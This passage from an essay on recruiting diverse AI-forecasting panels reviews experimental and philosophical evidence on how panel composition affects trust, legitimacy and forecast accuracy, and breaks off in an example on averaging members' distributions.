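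The effects on trust were similar. Before any adjustment for the photographs, 35% of participants distrusted the Federal Reserve's ability to manage unemployment and inflation, and 44% doubted that it cared about all Americans. Among white women and Black participants, seeing Bostic or Daly reduced distrust by about 10–20% of its average level, and most of these reductions were statistically significant. White men's trust did not change significantly, but Hispanic men distrusted the Federal Reserve's economic management more when they saw Bostic or, especially, Daly. The committee had no Hispanic members at the time, so the researchers could not test whether seeing a Hispanic official would have reassured them.

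White women responded to Bostic although he shares neither their race nor their sex. D'Acunto and colleagues conclude that a taste for diversity explains the results better than a preference for people like oneself. White men who supported the Black Lives Matter movement or thought that women faced discrimination also responded more to Bostic and Daly than other white men did.

Similarity seems to matter more when people judge individual scientists. Druckman, Ognyanova and colleagues (2025), in *Representation in science and trust in scientists in the USA*, found that groups with less trust in science, including women, Black people, rural residents and religious people, trusted scientists more when they shared the group's characteristics. These groups saw such scientists as more benevolent and, in most cases, as having more integrity. Groups with high trust in science were mostly indifferent.

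This difference affects how many readers one appointment can reassure. If people value diversity in general, the economist might reassure readers who have never been to Kenya. But if they mainly trust people like themselves, she might reassure Kenyans and have little effect on rural Americans. A six-person panel would have to give up another seat to represent them.

Diversity may also affect whether people read a forecast. D'Acunto and colleagues later asked 2,933 of the same participants to choose between an article quoting a Federal Reserve official and one quoting an official from the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress. Women were 13 percentage points more likely to choose the Federal Reserve article when it named a woman, Michelle Bowman, than when it named a man, Richard Clarida. Men's choices differed by only about 3 points.

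The researchers drew attention to diversity the committee already had, whereas an organiser filling a seat changes who is on the panel. In a separate check, seeing Daly or Bostic led people to think the committee had about one more woman or minority member. Unlike a forecasting panel, the Federal Reserve also has power over people's jobs and mortgages. The experiment measured whether people moved their expectations towards the committee's forecasts, so if those forecasts had been badly wrong, the photographs would have made participants' expectations less accurate.

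### Industry scientists on an environmental board

An experiment about a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advisory board gives a less favourable result for mixed panels. In 2017 the EPA barred scientists who held its research grants from its Science Advisory Board, and the share of academics fell while the share of industry scientists rose. Drummond, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Public perceptions of federal science advisory boards depend on their composition*, asked 900 Americans about a board that was 80% industry scientists, 80% academics, or half of each.

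The evenly split board usually scored between the mostly academic and mostly industry boards, though it should have done best if people valued professional diversity for its own sake. On a seven-point scale, participants with average political views trusted the mostly academic board to be unbiased 0.44 points more than the mostly industry one, and the evenly split board 0.28 points more. These figures adjust for participants' values and backgrounds. Without the adjustment, the evenly split board clearly beat the mostly industry one only on the question of whether it would promote business interests.

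Political outlook made a large difference. According to the regression, someone two points more liberal than average, again on a seven-point scale, would put about 0.9 points more trust in the mostly academic board to be unbiased than in the mostly industry one. Someone two points more conservative than average would trust the two boards about equally.

Adding AI company staff to a panel of academics makes it more diverse in profession and may improve its forecasts. But if people react as Drummond's participants did, at least those on the left would trust the panel less. The EPA regulates the companies that employ industry scientists, which makes a conflict of interest easy to see. The conflict is less direct on a panel that only forecasts, though readers may still suspect that AI company employees have reasons to predict rapid progress.

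### What happens once people see the advice

Drummond's participants knew who sat on the board but not what it had recommended. Many of the same researchers also ran an experiment in which people learned both. In *Industry‐Dominated Science Advisory Boards Are Perceived To Be Legitimate*, Árvai, Gray and colleagues (2020) showed participants boards with different proportions of academic and industry scientists, along with decisions based on real EPA deliberations. Participants still thought that industry-dominated boards were more strongly motivated to protect business, but the researchers found no effect of composition on perceived legitimacy or on satisfaction with the boards. People gave a board higher ratings when it recommended stricter control of risks, regardless of its composition.

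A panel's membership may therefore matter most to people who know little else about the panel. They could include a newspaper reader who sees a list of names when it launches, but not an official who reads its forecasts every month.

Himmelroos, Jäske and Setälä (2025), in *Public trust in advisory mini-publics*, reached a partly similar conclusion about a citizens' jury, in which randomly selected members of the public hear from experts and then make recommendations. They told 2,992 Finns about a real jury that considered climate policy in 2021. They varied whether respondents learned who organised the jury, how its members were chosen, how its members learned about the subject, and what it recommended.

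Reading the jury's recommendations and the reasons for them increased overall trust in it, but information about its design did not. Telling people how the jury selected its members did raise some aspects of trust, and some information about its procedures raised trust among people critical of ambitious climate policies. So an organiser may gain more trust by publishing members' reasoning than by publicising their backgrounds, though the backgrounds may matter to readers who start out suspicious.

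These two experiments also suggest that recruiting a diverse panel is not always enough to earn trust. If people judge advisers partly by whether they like the advice, a diverse panel that forecasts heavy job losses could still lose the trust of readers who dislike the forecast. Forecasts differ from recommendations because someone can dislike a forecast and still believe it, but neither experiment tested whether this difference affects trust.

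### Councils and legislatures

Researchers have measured the effect of diversity on trust more precisely for political bodies, but that evidence applies less directly to forecasting panels. A council makes rules that people have to obey, and many voters think it ought to resemble them, whereas they may want a forecasting panel mainly to be right. The experiments also tend to compare all-male groups with groups that are half women, a larger contrast than most organisers face. LEAP's sampling frame, for instance, was 78% male.

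In *All Male Panels Erode Citizens' Perceptions of Democratic Legitimacy*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo summarise an American experiment they published in 2019. Participants read about an eight-member state legislative committee that either raised or lowered penalties for sexual harassment. Men, women, Republicans and Democrats all rated the process as more legitimate when half the members were women, whatever the committee decided. But gender balance improved people's opinion of the decision only when the committee weakened women's rights. When the committee dealt with the mistreatment of farm animals instead, gender balance improved ratings of the process but not of the decision.

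The same researchers, Clayton, O’Brien and Piscopo, later extended the work to 12 democracies in the Americas, Europe and Australasia, surveying more than 17,000 people for *Electoral Gender Quotas and Democratic Legitimacy* (2025). Participants read about a local council that was all male, half women with no explanation, or half women because a rule required parties to run equal numbers of men and women. The researchers analysed answers from 13,274 participants, after removing those who rushed or misremembered the council's decision.

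Kao, Lust and colleagues (2023), in *Female Representation and Legitimacy*, interviewed 4,754 people by phone in Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, where attitudes to women in politics are more conservative. Gender balance slightly improved ratings of both a legislative committee and its decision on penalties for domestic violence. It had no clear effect on whether participants thought the public would accept the decision. The researchers had expected gender balance to make people see the committee as less legitimate.

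The table compares these effects with the one for the EPA board. The EPA figure is the 0.44-point difference divided by the standard deviation of answers implied by the regression.

| Comparison | What participants rated | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gender-balanced or all-male council, 12 democracies, sexual harassment policy | Process | 0.85 |
| | Decision | 0.30 |
| Gender-balanced or all-male council, 12 democracies, animal mistreatment policy | Process | 0.70 |
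| | Decision | 0.14 |
| Gender-balanced or all-male committee, Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia | Process | 0.13 |
| | Decision | 0.07 |
| Mostly academic or mostly industry EPA board, United States | Trust that it would be unbiased | 0.28 |

A difference of 0.85 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 80th, while 0.13 would move them only to the 55th. Part of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded. In the 12-country study, one of the three questions about process asked people to think about the council's gender composition before saying how fair it was. A gain as large as 0.85 is unlikely when readers have to notice a panel's composition for themselves.

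The figures for decisions are much smaller. They are also more relevant to a forecast, because an organiser wants people to accept the panel's conclusions as well as its procedures. In Jordan, Morocco and Tunisia, what the committee decided affected ratings of the decision almost 8.5 times as much as gender balance did, and ratings of the process about four times as much. In the EPA experiment with recommendations, membership had no detectable effect on perceived legitimacy.

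How a panel becomes diverse can also affect trust in it. Across the 12 countries, the equal-candidates rule reduced the benefit of gender balance only slightly, by 0.08 standard deviations for the harassment decision and 0.11 for the process. The reduction was much larger in the United States and Britain, where people rated the decision of a gender-balanced council elected under the rule no higher than that of an all-male one, though they still thought its process was fairer. If readers judge panels the same way, an organiser who announces that one seat is reserved for an African economist might gain less trust from British and American readers than her appointment would otherwise bring.

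Appointing one person may also be too little to raise trust. Clayton and colleagues report that in their American experiment, a committee with one woman gained none of the legitimacy that a balanced one did. In the Federal Reserve experiment, one photograph was enough to change some people's trust, but it showed a senior official presenting the committee's work, while the lone woman was one name among eight legislators. The economist might do more for the panel's reputation by presenting its forecasts than by only appearing in the list of members.

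### Why officials use forecasts or ignore them

All of these experiments measured the public's reactions, but AI forecasting panels mainly hope to influence policymakers. Officials may respond differently because they often know the field and have to defend their decisions to others. Ukraine's objection to a Russian member of the UN's AI panel showed that governments do notice who is on a panel.

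The other evidence on officials is mostly cases and the opinions of people who work with forecasts. In their essay for the Institute for Progress, Leech and Yagudin argue that officials need different things from a forecast depending on their jobs. Someone who funds science may want to know which projects are risky, to balance them against safer ones, while another official needs to prepare for the worst case. They add that the reasoning behind a forecast can expose an assumption the official had not noticed or offer a contrary view. A member with an unusual outlook could therefore be useful to a minister without changing the aggregate, provided the panel publishes her reasons.

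Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, gave another reason a forecast may have limited influence. At the Harvard Kennedy School session, she said she wanted to use predictive tools up to the point of decision, but a human should remain responsible for what happened next. She was talking about AI tools, but the same applies to a panel's forecasts. An official who must answer for a decision cannot justify it by citing a probability alone, however much she trusts the people who produced it.

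American intelligence agencies have been involved in crowd forecasting for years. Besides the tournament that one of their research agencies funded, Leech and Yagudin mention a study in which intelligence analysts traded forecasts on a prediction market, where people bet on future events. Policymakers did not necessarily use the results, and officials had some reason to be cautious. From early December 2021, US intelligence described the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine as "notable" and later "very high". Users of the forecasting site Metaculus did not put the probability above 50% until mid-February 2022. On 18 February, days before the battle for Kyiv, they gave only a 15% chance that Russian troops would enter the city.

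In that case, an official who listened to the intelligence agencies and ignored the crowd would have been warned earlier. The reverse happened with COVID-19, when an anonymous Metaculus user gave one of the earliest warnings while many public health experts and journalists were ignoring or playing down the risk. A minister would not have known the user's employer, nationality or profession, and so could not have been reassured by them. Both examples rely on hindsight, since officials at the time could not have known which source to prefer.

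Officials may also ignore a source because it is hard to use rather than because they distrust its members. Leech and Yagudin point out that prediction markets need to be large, legal and accessible to work well, and that American regulators ordered PredictIt, one of the largest, to close its US business in 2022, although it won a temporary stay. Recruiting more diverse traders would not have solved that legal problem.

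### Whether a good track record wins trust

Appointing the British forecaster could also win trust, if people value his record. His scores are public, but people can respond to them only if they look them up. Leech and Yagudin cite the American pundit Scott Adams, who was popular even though his predictions had done somewhat worse than a coin flip. One pundit is weak evidence, and people may follow pundits for entertainment, but his popularity shows that a pundit can attract an audience without a good record.

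The experiments on composition did not show participants how accurate a panel had been, so we can't tell from them whether diversity or a track record earns more trust. In the Finnish study, which offers the nearest comparison, learning that jurors had studied the issue and questioned experts did not increase people's overall trust in the jury. People might respond more to a record of successful forecasts, since studying a subject is different from forecasting it well.

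People may also trust a panel for different reasons. Himmelroos and colleagues describe earlier research on a citizens' assembly on electoral reform in British Columbia. People with populist attitudes were especially likely to trust the assembly if they thought it included people like them. Those without such attitudes were more inclined to follow its advice if they thought its members had become experts. These were correlations, but if the pattern holds for AI panels, the economist and the British forecaster would win over different people.

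An organiser could test this by showing everyone the same AI forecast and varying whether the panel includes the economist and whether it has a published record of accurate forecasts. With half the participants in each condition, detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations four times out of five would take about 3,100 people. That is feasible with the public but not with senior officials. With 200 officials, the experiment would reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the effect of replacing a mostly industry EPA board with a mostly academic one.

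## Does a panel owe anyone representation if it makes forecasts no better?

Suppose an experiment like that one found that officials trust a panel much more when it includes the economist from Nairobi. The organiser would still have to decide whether extra trust is a good reason to appoint her. Suppose also that including her would not change the panel's error, so accuracy gives no reason to choose her. There are still three arguments for appointing her: more people might use the forecasts, the people AI affects might have a right to a place on the panel, and outsiders might have better grounds for believing the panel.

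### An ignored forecast does no good

The argument from trust treats representation as a means to an end:

1. A forecast does good only if somebody makes a better decision because of it.
2. People are more likely to use a panel's forecasts if they trust the panel.
3. Some of the people whose decisions matter would put more trust in a more diverse panel.
4. The benefit of their using the forecasts would outweigh any loss of quality.

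Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth, made correct prophecies that saved nobody because nobody believed them. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, uses her to argue against three philosophers who hold that nobody has expert authority without the public's trust. He argues that expert authority concerns what other people ought to believe, whether or not they do. He seems right that disbelief didn't make Cassandra any less correct, but the argument from trust is about the benefit lost when people don't believe a correct forecast.

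A panel's expected benefit is the chance that officials follow its forecasts, multiplied by how much following them improves on what the officials would have decided on their own. The numbers here are invented.

| Panel | Gain when officials follow it | Chance that they follow it | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 10 | 30% | 3 |
| Slightly less accurate but more trusted | 8 | 50% | 4 |
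| Misleading and very widely trusted | −2 | 80% | −1.6 |

The second panel does more good than the first, although its forecasts are worth a fifth less. It would still do more good as long as officials followed it more than 37.5% of the time. The third panel leaves officials worse off than if they had relied on their own judgement. Because they trust it more and so follow it more often, the expected harm is nearly three times the 0.6 it would be if they followed it only 30% of the time.

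By the same formula, a small gain in trust justifies only a small loss of accuracy. If diversity raises the chance that officials follow a panel from 30% to 33%, it is worthwhile only if the panel loses less than about 9% of its gain. Many of the effects in the trust experiments were small, and none of the experiments measured whether officials changed a decision, so a jump from 30% to 50% would be a bold assumption. But if including the economist doesn't reduce accuracy, any increase in use is worth having, provided that the panel is worth following.

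A critic should challenge that proviso. The formula would equally justify a famous chair, a handsome report or anything else that makes people believe the panel. Almost every organiser thinks their own panel is good, so those running the misleading panel would use the argument just as confidently. A defender can reply that only well-placed trust counts, meaning trust in a source that is reliable. The organiser then needs a reason to think the panel is reliable that doesn't depend on how many people trust it.

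### Trusted committees in Norway

*Science Advice in an Environment of Trust* examines the difference between trust and well-placed trust through Norway's temporary advisory committees, which the government sets up to study policy problems and recommend solutions. Their members can include scientists, civil servants, politicians and representatives of interest groups. The paper draws on the philosophical literature to propose three main conditions for trustworthy advice. The experts must have the relevant scientific competence, they must handle moral and political considerations responsibly, and the institution must be well designed, which includes independence, control of conflicts of interest and openness to scrutiny.

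Norwegians trust the committees, but the committees only partly meet these conditions. Their reports don't go through academic peer review. The government controls who sits on them, what they examine and who staffs their secretariats, and it has sometimes chosen members for political reasons. Most meetings are closed. Interest groups with a stake in the outcome often have seats. Committee members and users of the reports told researchers that this was no great problem, and many thought it important that powerful groups took part. Appointing these groups can therefore make a committee more acceptable to the people involved but also give outsiders a reason to doubt its advice.

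The study covers the committees' procedures but not the quality of their advice, so it doesn't show that Norwegians' trust was misplaced. It also concludes that advice can deserve trust without meeting every condition in full. Committee members must have relevant competence, but they don't always need to come from a range of disciplines. A tax committee made up mostly of economists may be less than ideal and still deserve trust. By that standard, turning down the economist wouldn't by itself make the panel in the earlier example untrustworthy. A panel with no competence in its subject wouldn't deserve trust even if it had members from every continent.

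Forecasting panels have an advantage over the Norwegian committees because scores can show whether a panel is reliable on questions that resolve soon. For a forecast about 2050, the organiser has no such scores and may not know whether extra trust in the panel would do good or harm.

### Fairness to the people AI affects

A different argument makes representation a matter of what the panel owes people:

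1. Knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to decide for them.
2. Anyone who exercises power over people needs a justification that those people could reasonably accept.
3. AI forecasts influence decisions about jobs, safety and public money, including decisions that affect people in countries with few AI experts.
4. People whom the panel leaves out could reasonably reject an arrangement that gives them no part in it.

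The first two premises come from theories of democratic authority. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) calls inferring authority from expertise the "expert/boss fallacy". He replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On his view, a justification need only be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view, which exclude, for instance, those of people who think their own race has a right to rule others. The third and fourth premises extend his ideas from governments to panels.

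Estlund thinks that fairness is not enough even for governments. Choosing between two policies by coin flip gives everyone an equal chance of influencing the outcome, because nobody can influence it, and it costs much less than an election. Yet hardly anybody would accept being governed this way. Estlund concludes that democracy has authority partly because it tends to make good decisions. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict a jailer should respect even if it may be mistaken, but only because trials are reasonably good at separating the guilty from the innocent.

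Estlund therefore looks for the procedure that makes the best decisions among those acceptable to qualified points of view. By this standard, a panel could give up some accuracy to be acceptable, but a panel that forecast no better than chance would have no claim to authority, however fairly the organiser chose its members. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of his theory, argues that his case against rule by experts does not rule out every form of it.

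The obvious objection to requiring representation is that a panel has no authority over anyone. It publishes probabilities, and a government decides what to do. Estlund himself remarks that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not from medical expertise. But a diagnosis is right or wrong whether or not the patient consents, and a forecast is much more like a diagnosis than an operation.

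Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, gives the objection some support. She argues that public policy should rest on good science and be democratically legitimate, but that these demands conflict because most citizens cannot assess the science. She proposes that citizens judge which experts to trust instead. She argues that anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can check whether experts have published in the field, whether they have conflicts of interest, whether they answer their critics and whether most trustworthy experts agree. On this account, a panel owes the public enough information to make those checks, which is a much weaker obligation than giving them seats.

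Anderson designed her criteria for subjects such as climate science, and they fit AI forecasting less well. She ranks expertise by publications, citations and prizes, but specialists in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were no more accurate overall than superforecasters. She also advises lay people to suspend judgement until the experts reach a consensus, which may come too late for a government that has to decide about AI now. Peter, in *Political authority and expertise*, notes that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has robust enough expertise. Forecasting AI in 2050 is one such issue. The lack of expertise weakens the experts' claim to make those forecasts alone, but it doesn't show that anyone else would make them better.

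### Where values enter a forecast

A defender of the fairness argument can reply that a panel makes judgements about values as well as facts. Anderson says that scientists have no special expertise in the value judgements that go into applied science, and that citizens of a democracy may criticise a theory for using bad values or leaving out good ones.

One way values enter science is through inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. *Science Advice in an Environment of Trust* recounts the philosopher Heather Douglas's 2000 argument that this risk obliges scientists to make ethical judgements about how much evidence to demand. If wrongly calling a chemical safe would kill people, while wrongly calling it dangerous would only reduce its maker's sales, a scientist has good reason to demand strong evidence before calling it safe.

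A panel that gives probabilities can leave much of this judgement to others. For example, it can give a 12% chance that AI will wipe out a country's call-centre jobs by 2030, rather than declare whether it will happen. Suppose a retraining programme costs 2 and would prevent a loss of 10 if the jobs disappear. A government should pay for it only if the probability is above 2/10, or 20%. In a poorer country, where workers have no savings and the loss would be 40, the threshold is 2/40, or 5%. At 12%, only the poorer country's government should pay for the programme, and the panel doesn't need to share either government's values.

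But somebody has to decide whether the panel forecasts call-centre jobs or AI companies' revenue, and what counts as a job. A question about registered employment would miss everyone who works informally. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only mainly non-physical occupations, so a system could qualify without being able to do any farm work. Somebody also has to decide whether a 12% chance of mass unemployment goes in the headline or an appendix.

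Organisers might be tempted to build their view of which errors matter most into the scoring. Suppose they consider a missed warning four times as bad as a false alarm, so they multiply the Brier penalty by four whenever the event happens. A member who believes the probability is q and reports p then expects a penalty of

4q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is smallest when p = 4q / (1 + 3q). If she believes 20%, she does best by reporting 0.8 / 1.6, or 50%. The panel would produce exaggerated forecasts, and governments that applied their own thresholds to them would count the same concern twice.

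Giving a whole question four times the weight, whatever its outcome, avoids this problem because honesty remains the best policy. However, the weights can change which forecaster counts as more accurate. Imagine that the British forecaster and the economist have both answered many questions on two subjects, with these average Brier scores:

| | AI company revenue | Jobs in poorer countries | Average with equal weights | Average if jobs count three times as much |
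|---|---|---|---|---|
| British forecaster | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Economist | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Lower scores are better, so he wins if the questions are weighted equally and she wins if questions about jobs count for more. Whether a candidate improves the panel's forecasts therefore depends partly on which questions the organiser thinks are worth asking.

The reply succeeds, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the fairness argument's. It supports the view that people affected by AI have a claim to influence the questions, definitions and weights, but not that they have a claim to supply the probabilities. An organiser could assign those choices about questions, definitions and weights to a separate group. The exception is a panel whose members also choose the questions or decide the answers, as LEAP's will if they vote on whether AGI exists. Excluding people from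 forecasting on such a panel also excludes them from decisions that involve values.

### Agreement as evidence for outsiders

The remaining argument starts from the position of somebody who reads a forecast and cannot check it:

1. Most people have to judge AI forecasters from the outside, by indirect signs.
2. Agreement among forecasters is stronger evidence if they are unlikely to make the same mistake.
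3. Forecasters with different methods, information and interests are less likely to make the same mistake.
4. Outsiders can see at least some of these differences.

If so, an outsider has more reason to believe a forecast of 60% when a diverse panel agrees on it than when a uniform panel does.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He considers five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, appraisals such as credentials, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Counting the experts on each side can badly mislead the novice. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever he believes, their agreement adds no evidence beyond his own opinion.

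Goldman proves this with probabilities. The strength of the evidence is the chance that all the experts would endorse a claim if it were true, divided by the chance that they would all endorse it if it were false. For two experts, each of these chances is the chance that the first endorses the claim multiplied by the chance that the second then agrees.

If an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, her endorsement is twice as likely when a claim is true as when it is false, so an outsider who started at 50% should move to 67%. How much a second expert's endorsement adds depends on how that expert came to agree.

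| Second expert | Agrees with the first if the claim is true | Agrees with the first if the claim is false | Combined strength | Outsider's new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind follower | 100% | 100% | 2 | 67% |
| Usually follows, whether the claim is true or false | 90% | 90% | 2 | 67% |
| Partly independent | 90% | 60% | 3 | 75% |
| Independent and equally good | 80% | 40% | 4 | 80% |

Goldman calls the expert in the second row a "non-discriminating reflector". This expert doesn't always agree with the first, but is no more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong, so the agreement gives the outsider no new evidence.

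People can also duplicate one another without having met. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken by its strut, while one woman, Dawn, goes by its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time. If the millions say male and Dawn says female, Barnett thinks an observer should be about equally confident in each, because there are really only two opinions. If the two methods agree and their errors are independent, the observer's confidence should rise from 90% to almost 99%, so Dawn's agreement adds more than that of another million people who go by the strut.

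Other philosophers put more weight on how members of a community correct each other. According to *Science Advice in an Environment of Trust*, Naomi Oreskes thinks science deserves trust because scientists study the world at length and their community tests claims openly, through practices such as peer review. She puts less weight on scientists' individual characters. Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that a community needs critics with different background assumptions, since people rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Anderson likewise describes a scientific consensus as robust when the vast majority of diverse inquirers have converged on it. On these views, diverse members also catch one another's mistakes, but only if the panel lets them read and criticise each other's reasoning.

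Including people with different interests helps for a similar reason. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. For AI, it may be impossible to find well-informed people with no stake. Guerrero asks in *Living with Ignorance* what a novice should think when every available expert may be biased. One answer is to look for agreement between people with opposing biases. If an employee of an AI company and a critic of the industry both expect rapid progress, the company's commercial interest cannot explain why the critic agrees.

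This argument connects the legitimacy rationale to the accuracy rationale. If a uniform panel and a diverse one have the same average error but outsiders can't know this, an outsider still has reason to prefer the diverse panel, because she cannot rule out that the uniform panel's members share a bias. Given what she knows, she should expect a smaller error from the diverse panel, so her extra trust is a reasonable response to evidence. The diverse panel's advantage shrinks as scores accumulate, and Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Once both panels have proved equally accurate on hundreds of questions, she can learn little more from their membership about how they will do on similar ones. Membership matters most when panels are new or forecasts concern the distant future.

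### When the agreement misleads

The weak point is the assumption that differences visible to an outsider will produce different errors. LEAP's computer scientists, industry staff, economists and policy experts mostly agreed, and their median forecasts were too low on several questions about what AI systems could do. An outsider who treated the four professions as four independent confirmations would have been too confident. On those questions, the professions may have been closer to the second row of the table than to the last, where they appear to belong. Goldman notes that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by a common third party, even if they never influence each other.

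Philosophers also dispute how strictly to discount agreement between people who depend on one another. Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that his formal argument relies on an illegitimate assumption. Barnett discusses a related criticism by Jennifer Lackey. In his example, a student, Chad, copies Beth's answer in a logic exam. Chad's answer adds nothing if he copied blindly, but it is some evidence that Beth is good at logic if he first satisfied himself that she is. Likewise, if the economist tested the panel's reasoning against what she knows about African labour markets and ended up agreeing, her forecast would give an outsider some evidence even though the others had influenced it.

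So an organiser who wants outsiders to gain from the panel's diversity has to show them how the members reached their forecasts.

### Could the panel announce its reasons?

Philosophers since at least Immanuel Kant have tested policies by asking whether the people behind them could state their purpose openly without defeating it. Here the test would be whether a panel could announce, "We chose this member so that you would believe us," and still be believed.

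On its own, that announcement would undermine itself. Readers may have taken the economist's presence as a sign that the panel had consulted somebody who understands African labour markets. They now learn that the organiser would have appointed her for effect, whether the panel was good or bad. In Goldman's terms, her appointment is equally likely either way, so it is no evidence of the panel's quality.

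Other reasons still hold when they are made public. An organiser could say that the economist knows about a subject the other members have never studied, that she is likely to question assumptions they share, or that people in poorer countries should have a say in what the panel asks. Some appeals to credibility also hold. The Forecasting Research Institute said publicly that it wanted experts whom policymakers would be inclined to consult. Reading this should not reduce a policymaker's trust, because she already had her own reasons for consulting such people.

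An announcement can pass the test and still be unpopular. The experiments on gender quotas suggest that giving even a true and respectable reason for appointing the economist might reduce support for the panel. Under Estlund's distinction, a reader's objection has no moral weight if he trusts the panel less only because he thinks Africans should not advise his government, although it may still reduce the panel's influence.

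The test also doesn't require a panel to publish everything. *Science Advice in an Environment of Trust* warns that open meetings can make experts overcautious and expose them to lobbying, so secrecy sometimes serves the public. Watson also doubts that transparency necessarily leads people to trust experts. But a panel can announce that its discussions are confidential and explain why, whereas it would have much more trouble announcing that it included a member only for appearances.

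### Token members

Such a member is a token, someone whom an organiser appoints for appearances and gives little influence. The size of a panel alone can make a member nearly a token. In the earlier example, the economist's forecast of 20% lowered the mean of a six-person panel by 7.5 percentage points. If she joined 339 others whose mean was 65%, the same forecast would lower it by about 0.13 points. She could still matter on a large panel if she proposed questions or if others had to respond to her reasons, but readers could not tell from the list of members whether she did either.

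Tokenism misleads readers, who may think the panel has taken a region's views into account. It is also unfair to the member, who may have to speak for a continent whose people did not choose her. An economist at a university in Nairobi may have more in common with her colleagues in London than with a call-centre worker across town. An organiser who wants to know what African workers or ministries need from a forecast would get a more reliable answer by asking them than by treating one academic as their delegate.

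Experiments suggest that an organisation's reasons for seeking diversity also matter to potential members. Georgeac and Rattan (2022), in *The business case for diversity backfires*, compared employers' statements making the "business case", that diversity improves performance, with statements making the "fairness case", that it is the right thing to do. Fortune 500 companies used the business case far more often. But when 151 LGBTQ+ professionals each read one of the two statements, those who read the business case expected to feel less of a sense of belonging at the company, and were less attracted to it as a result. Later experiments found similar effects among women seeking jobs in science and engineering and among African American students, but not among male job seekers.

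The accuracy rationale and the argument from trust are both business cases in this sense, since they justify including members by their effect on the forecasts or on the panel's reputation. Only the fairness argument resembles the fairness case, so these findings don't favour the legitimacy rationale as a whole.

Starck, Sinclair and Shelton (2021), in *How university diversity rationales inform student preferences and outcomes*, found that White and Black Americans differed in which reasons for diversity they preferred. They asked 179 White and 171 Black participants to imagine applying to universities that gave different reasons for valuing diversity. The "instrumental" statement said that diversity enriches students' education, the "moral" one appealed to justice, and a control statement was about diversity in the curriculum. Participants rated how positively they felt about each university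 on a five-point scale.

| Statement | White participants | Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| Moral | 3.35 | 3.98 |
| Control | 3.59 | 3.66 |

White participants liked the instrumental statement best, while Black participants preferred the moral one. But Black participants rated the instrumental statement no lower than White participants did, and slightly higher than the control. Georgeac and Rattan, by contrast, found that the business case lowered African American students' expected sense of belonging compared with a control statement. The two studies measured different things, which may explain why their results differ, but together they don't show that a practical reason always puts people off.

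Starck and colleagues also coded the websites of 188 universities and compared the results with graduation rates. Where universities used little moral language, more instrumental language was associated with lower graduation rates for Black students, though this relationship fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The researchers doubt that the statements themselves cause the difference and think they more likely reflect a university's wider culture.

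Choosing an employer or a university is a much bigger commitment than answering a panel's questions once a month, and neither study included established experts or people outside the United States who might join an international body. A sense of belonging probably matters less to someone who submits forecasts from her own office, but it could still affect whether the economist accepts the invitation or speaks up when she disagrees.

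Appealing to fairness can also alienate some of the people it is meant to attract, according to The College Fix's *Companies promoting diversity as a corporate strategy turn off minorities*. Rattan told Personnel Today that she found it "incredibly interesting" that the best justification for diversity might be none at all. A company can leave its reasons unstated, but a panel has to state them if it wants outsiders to judge how it chose its members. The panel's invitation to the economist should therefore give the same reasons as its public announcement.

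## What does it mean when new members widen the spread of forecasts?

Suppose the economist from Nairobi accepts the invitation, and her first forecasts are far from everyone else's. The panel's published range widens. Some readers will conclude that the panel no longer understands the subject well, and others that the original members were overconfident. Readers can't tell which conclusion is right from the width of the range alone, partly because a range can be wide for different reasons.

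### Uncertainty and disagreement

Each member may be unsure what will happen, or members may be fairly sure of different outcomes. The error identity described earlier used only the differences between members' central forecasts. LEAP also asks members how unsure they are, so its organisers can separate each member's uncertainty from disagreement between members.

On many questions, LEAP's members give a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Murphy and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each member's answers and then averaged the distributions. The result is the pooled distribution, in which every outcome gets the mean of the probabilities that members gave it. Its variance has two parts:

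variance of the pooled distribution = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means

The average of the members' own variances measures uncertainty, and the variance of their means measures disagreement. Across all LEAP questions of this kind, uncertainty made up 49% of experts' total variance and disagreement 51%.

One of these questions asked what share of American work hours generative AI will assist in 2030. The median expert forecast 18%, up from about 4% in late 2024. The middle half of the pooled distribution runs from 7.3% to 34.6%, and its standard deviation is 22 percentage points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for 53% of the variance and disagreement among them for 47%. If an organiser had recruited only experts with the same mean forecast, and their individual uncertainty had been unchanged, the standard deviation would still have been about 16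 points, little more than a quarter lower.

Disagreement made up 35% of the variance in forecasts for the end of 2025 and 47% for 2030, while the total standard deviation rose from 5.7 to 22 points.

These splits depend on the shape of the researchers' fitted curve, because three percentiles give little information about a member's extreme expectations. Two simpler measures avoid that problem and give a similar result. The middle half of experts' central forecasts for 2030 ran from 9% to 30%, and the median expert's own 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%. Disagreement among the experts was therefore about as large as a typical expert's own uncertainty.

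### Two ways to average ten forecasts

A hypothetical panel has eight members who all expect an AI milestone in 2035, and each gives a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 5 years. Two new members join who expect it in 2055, with the same standard deviation.

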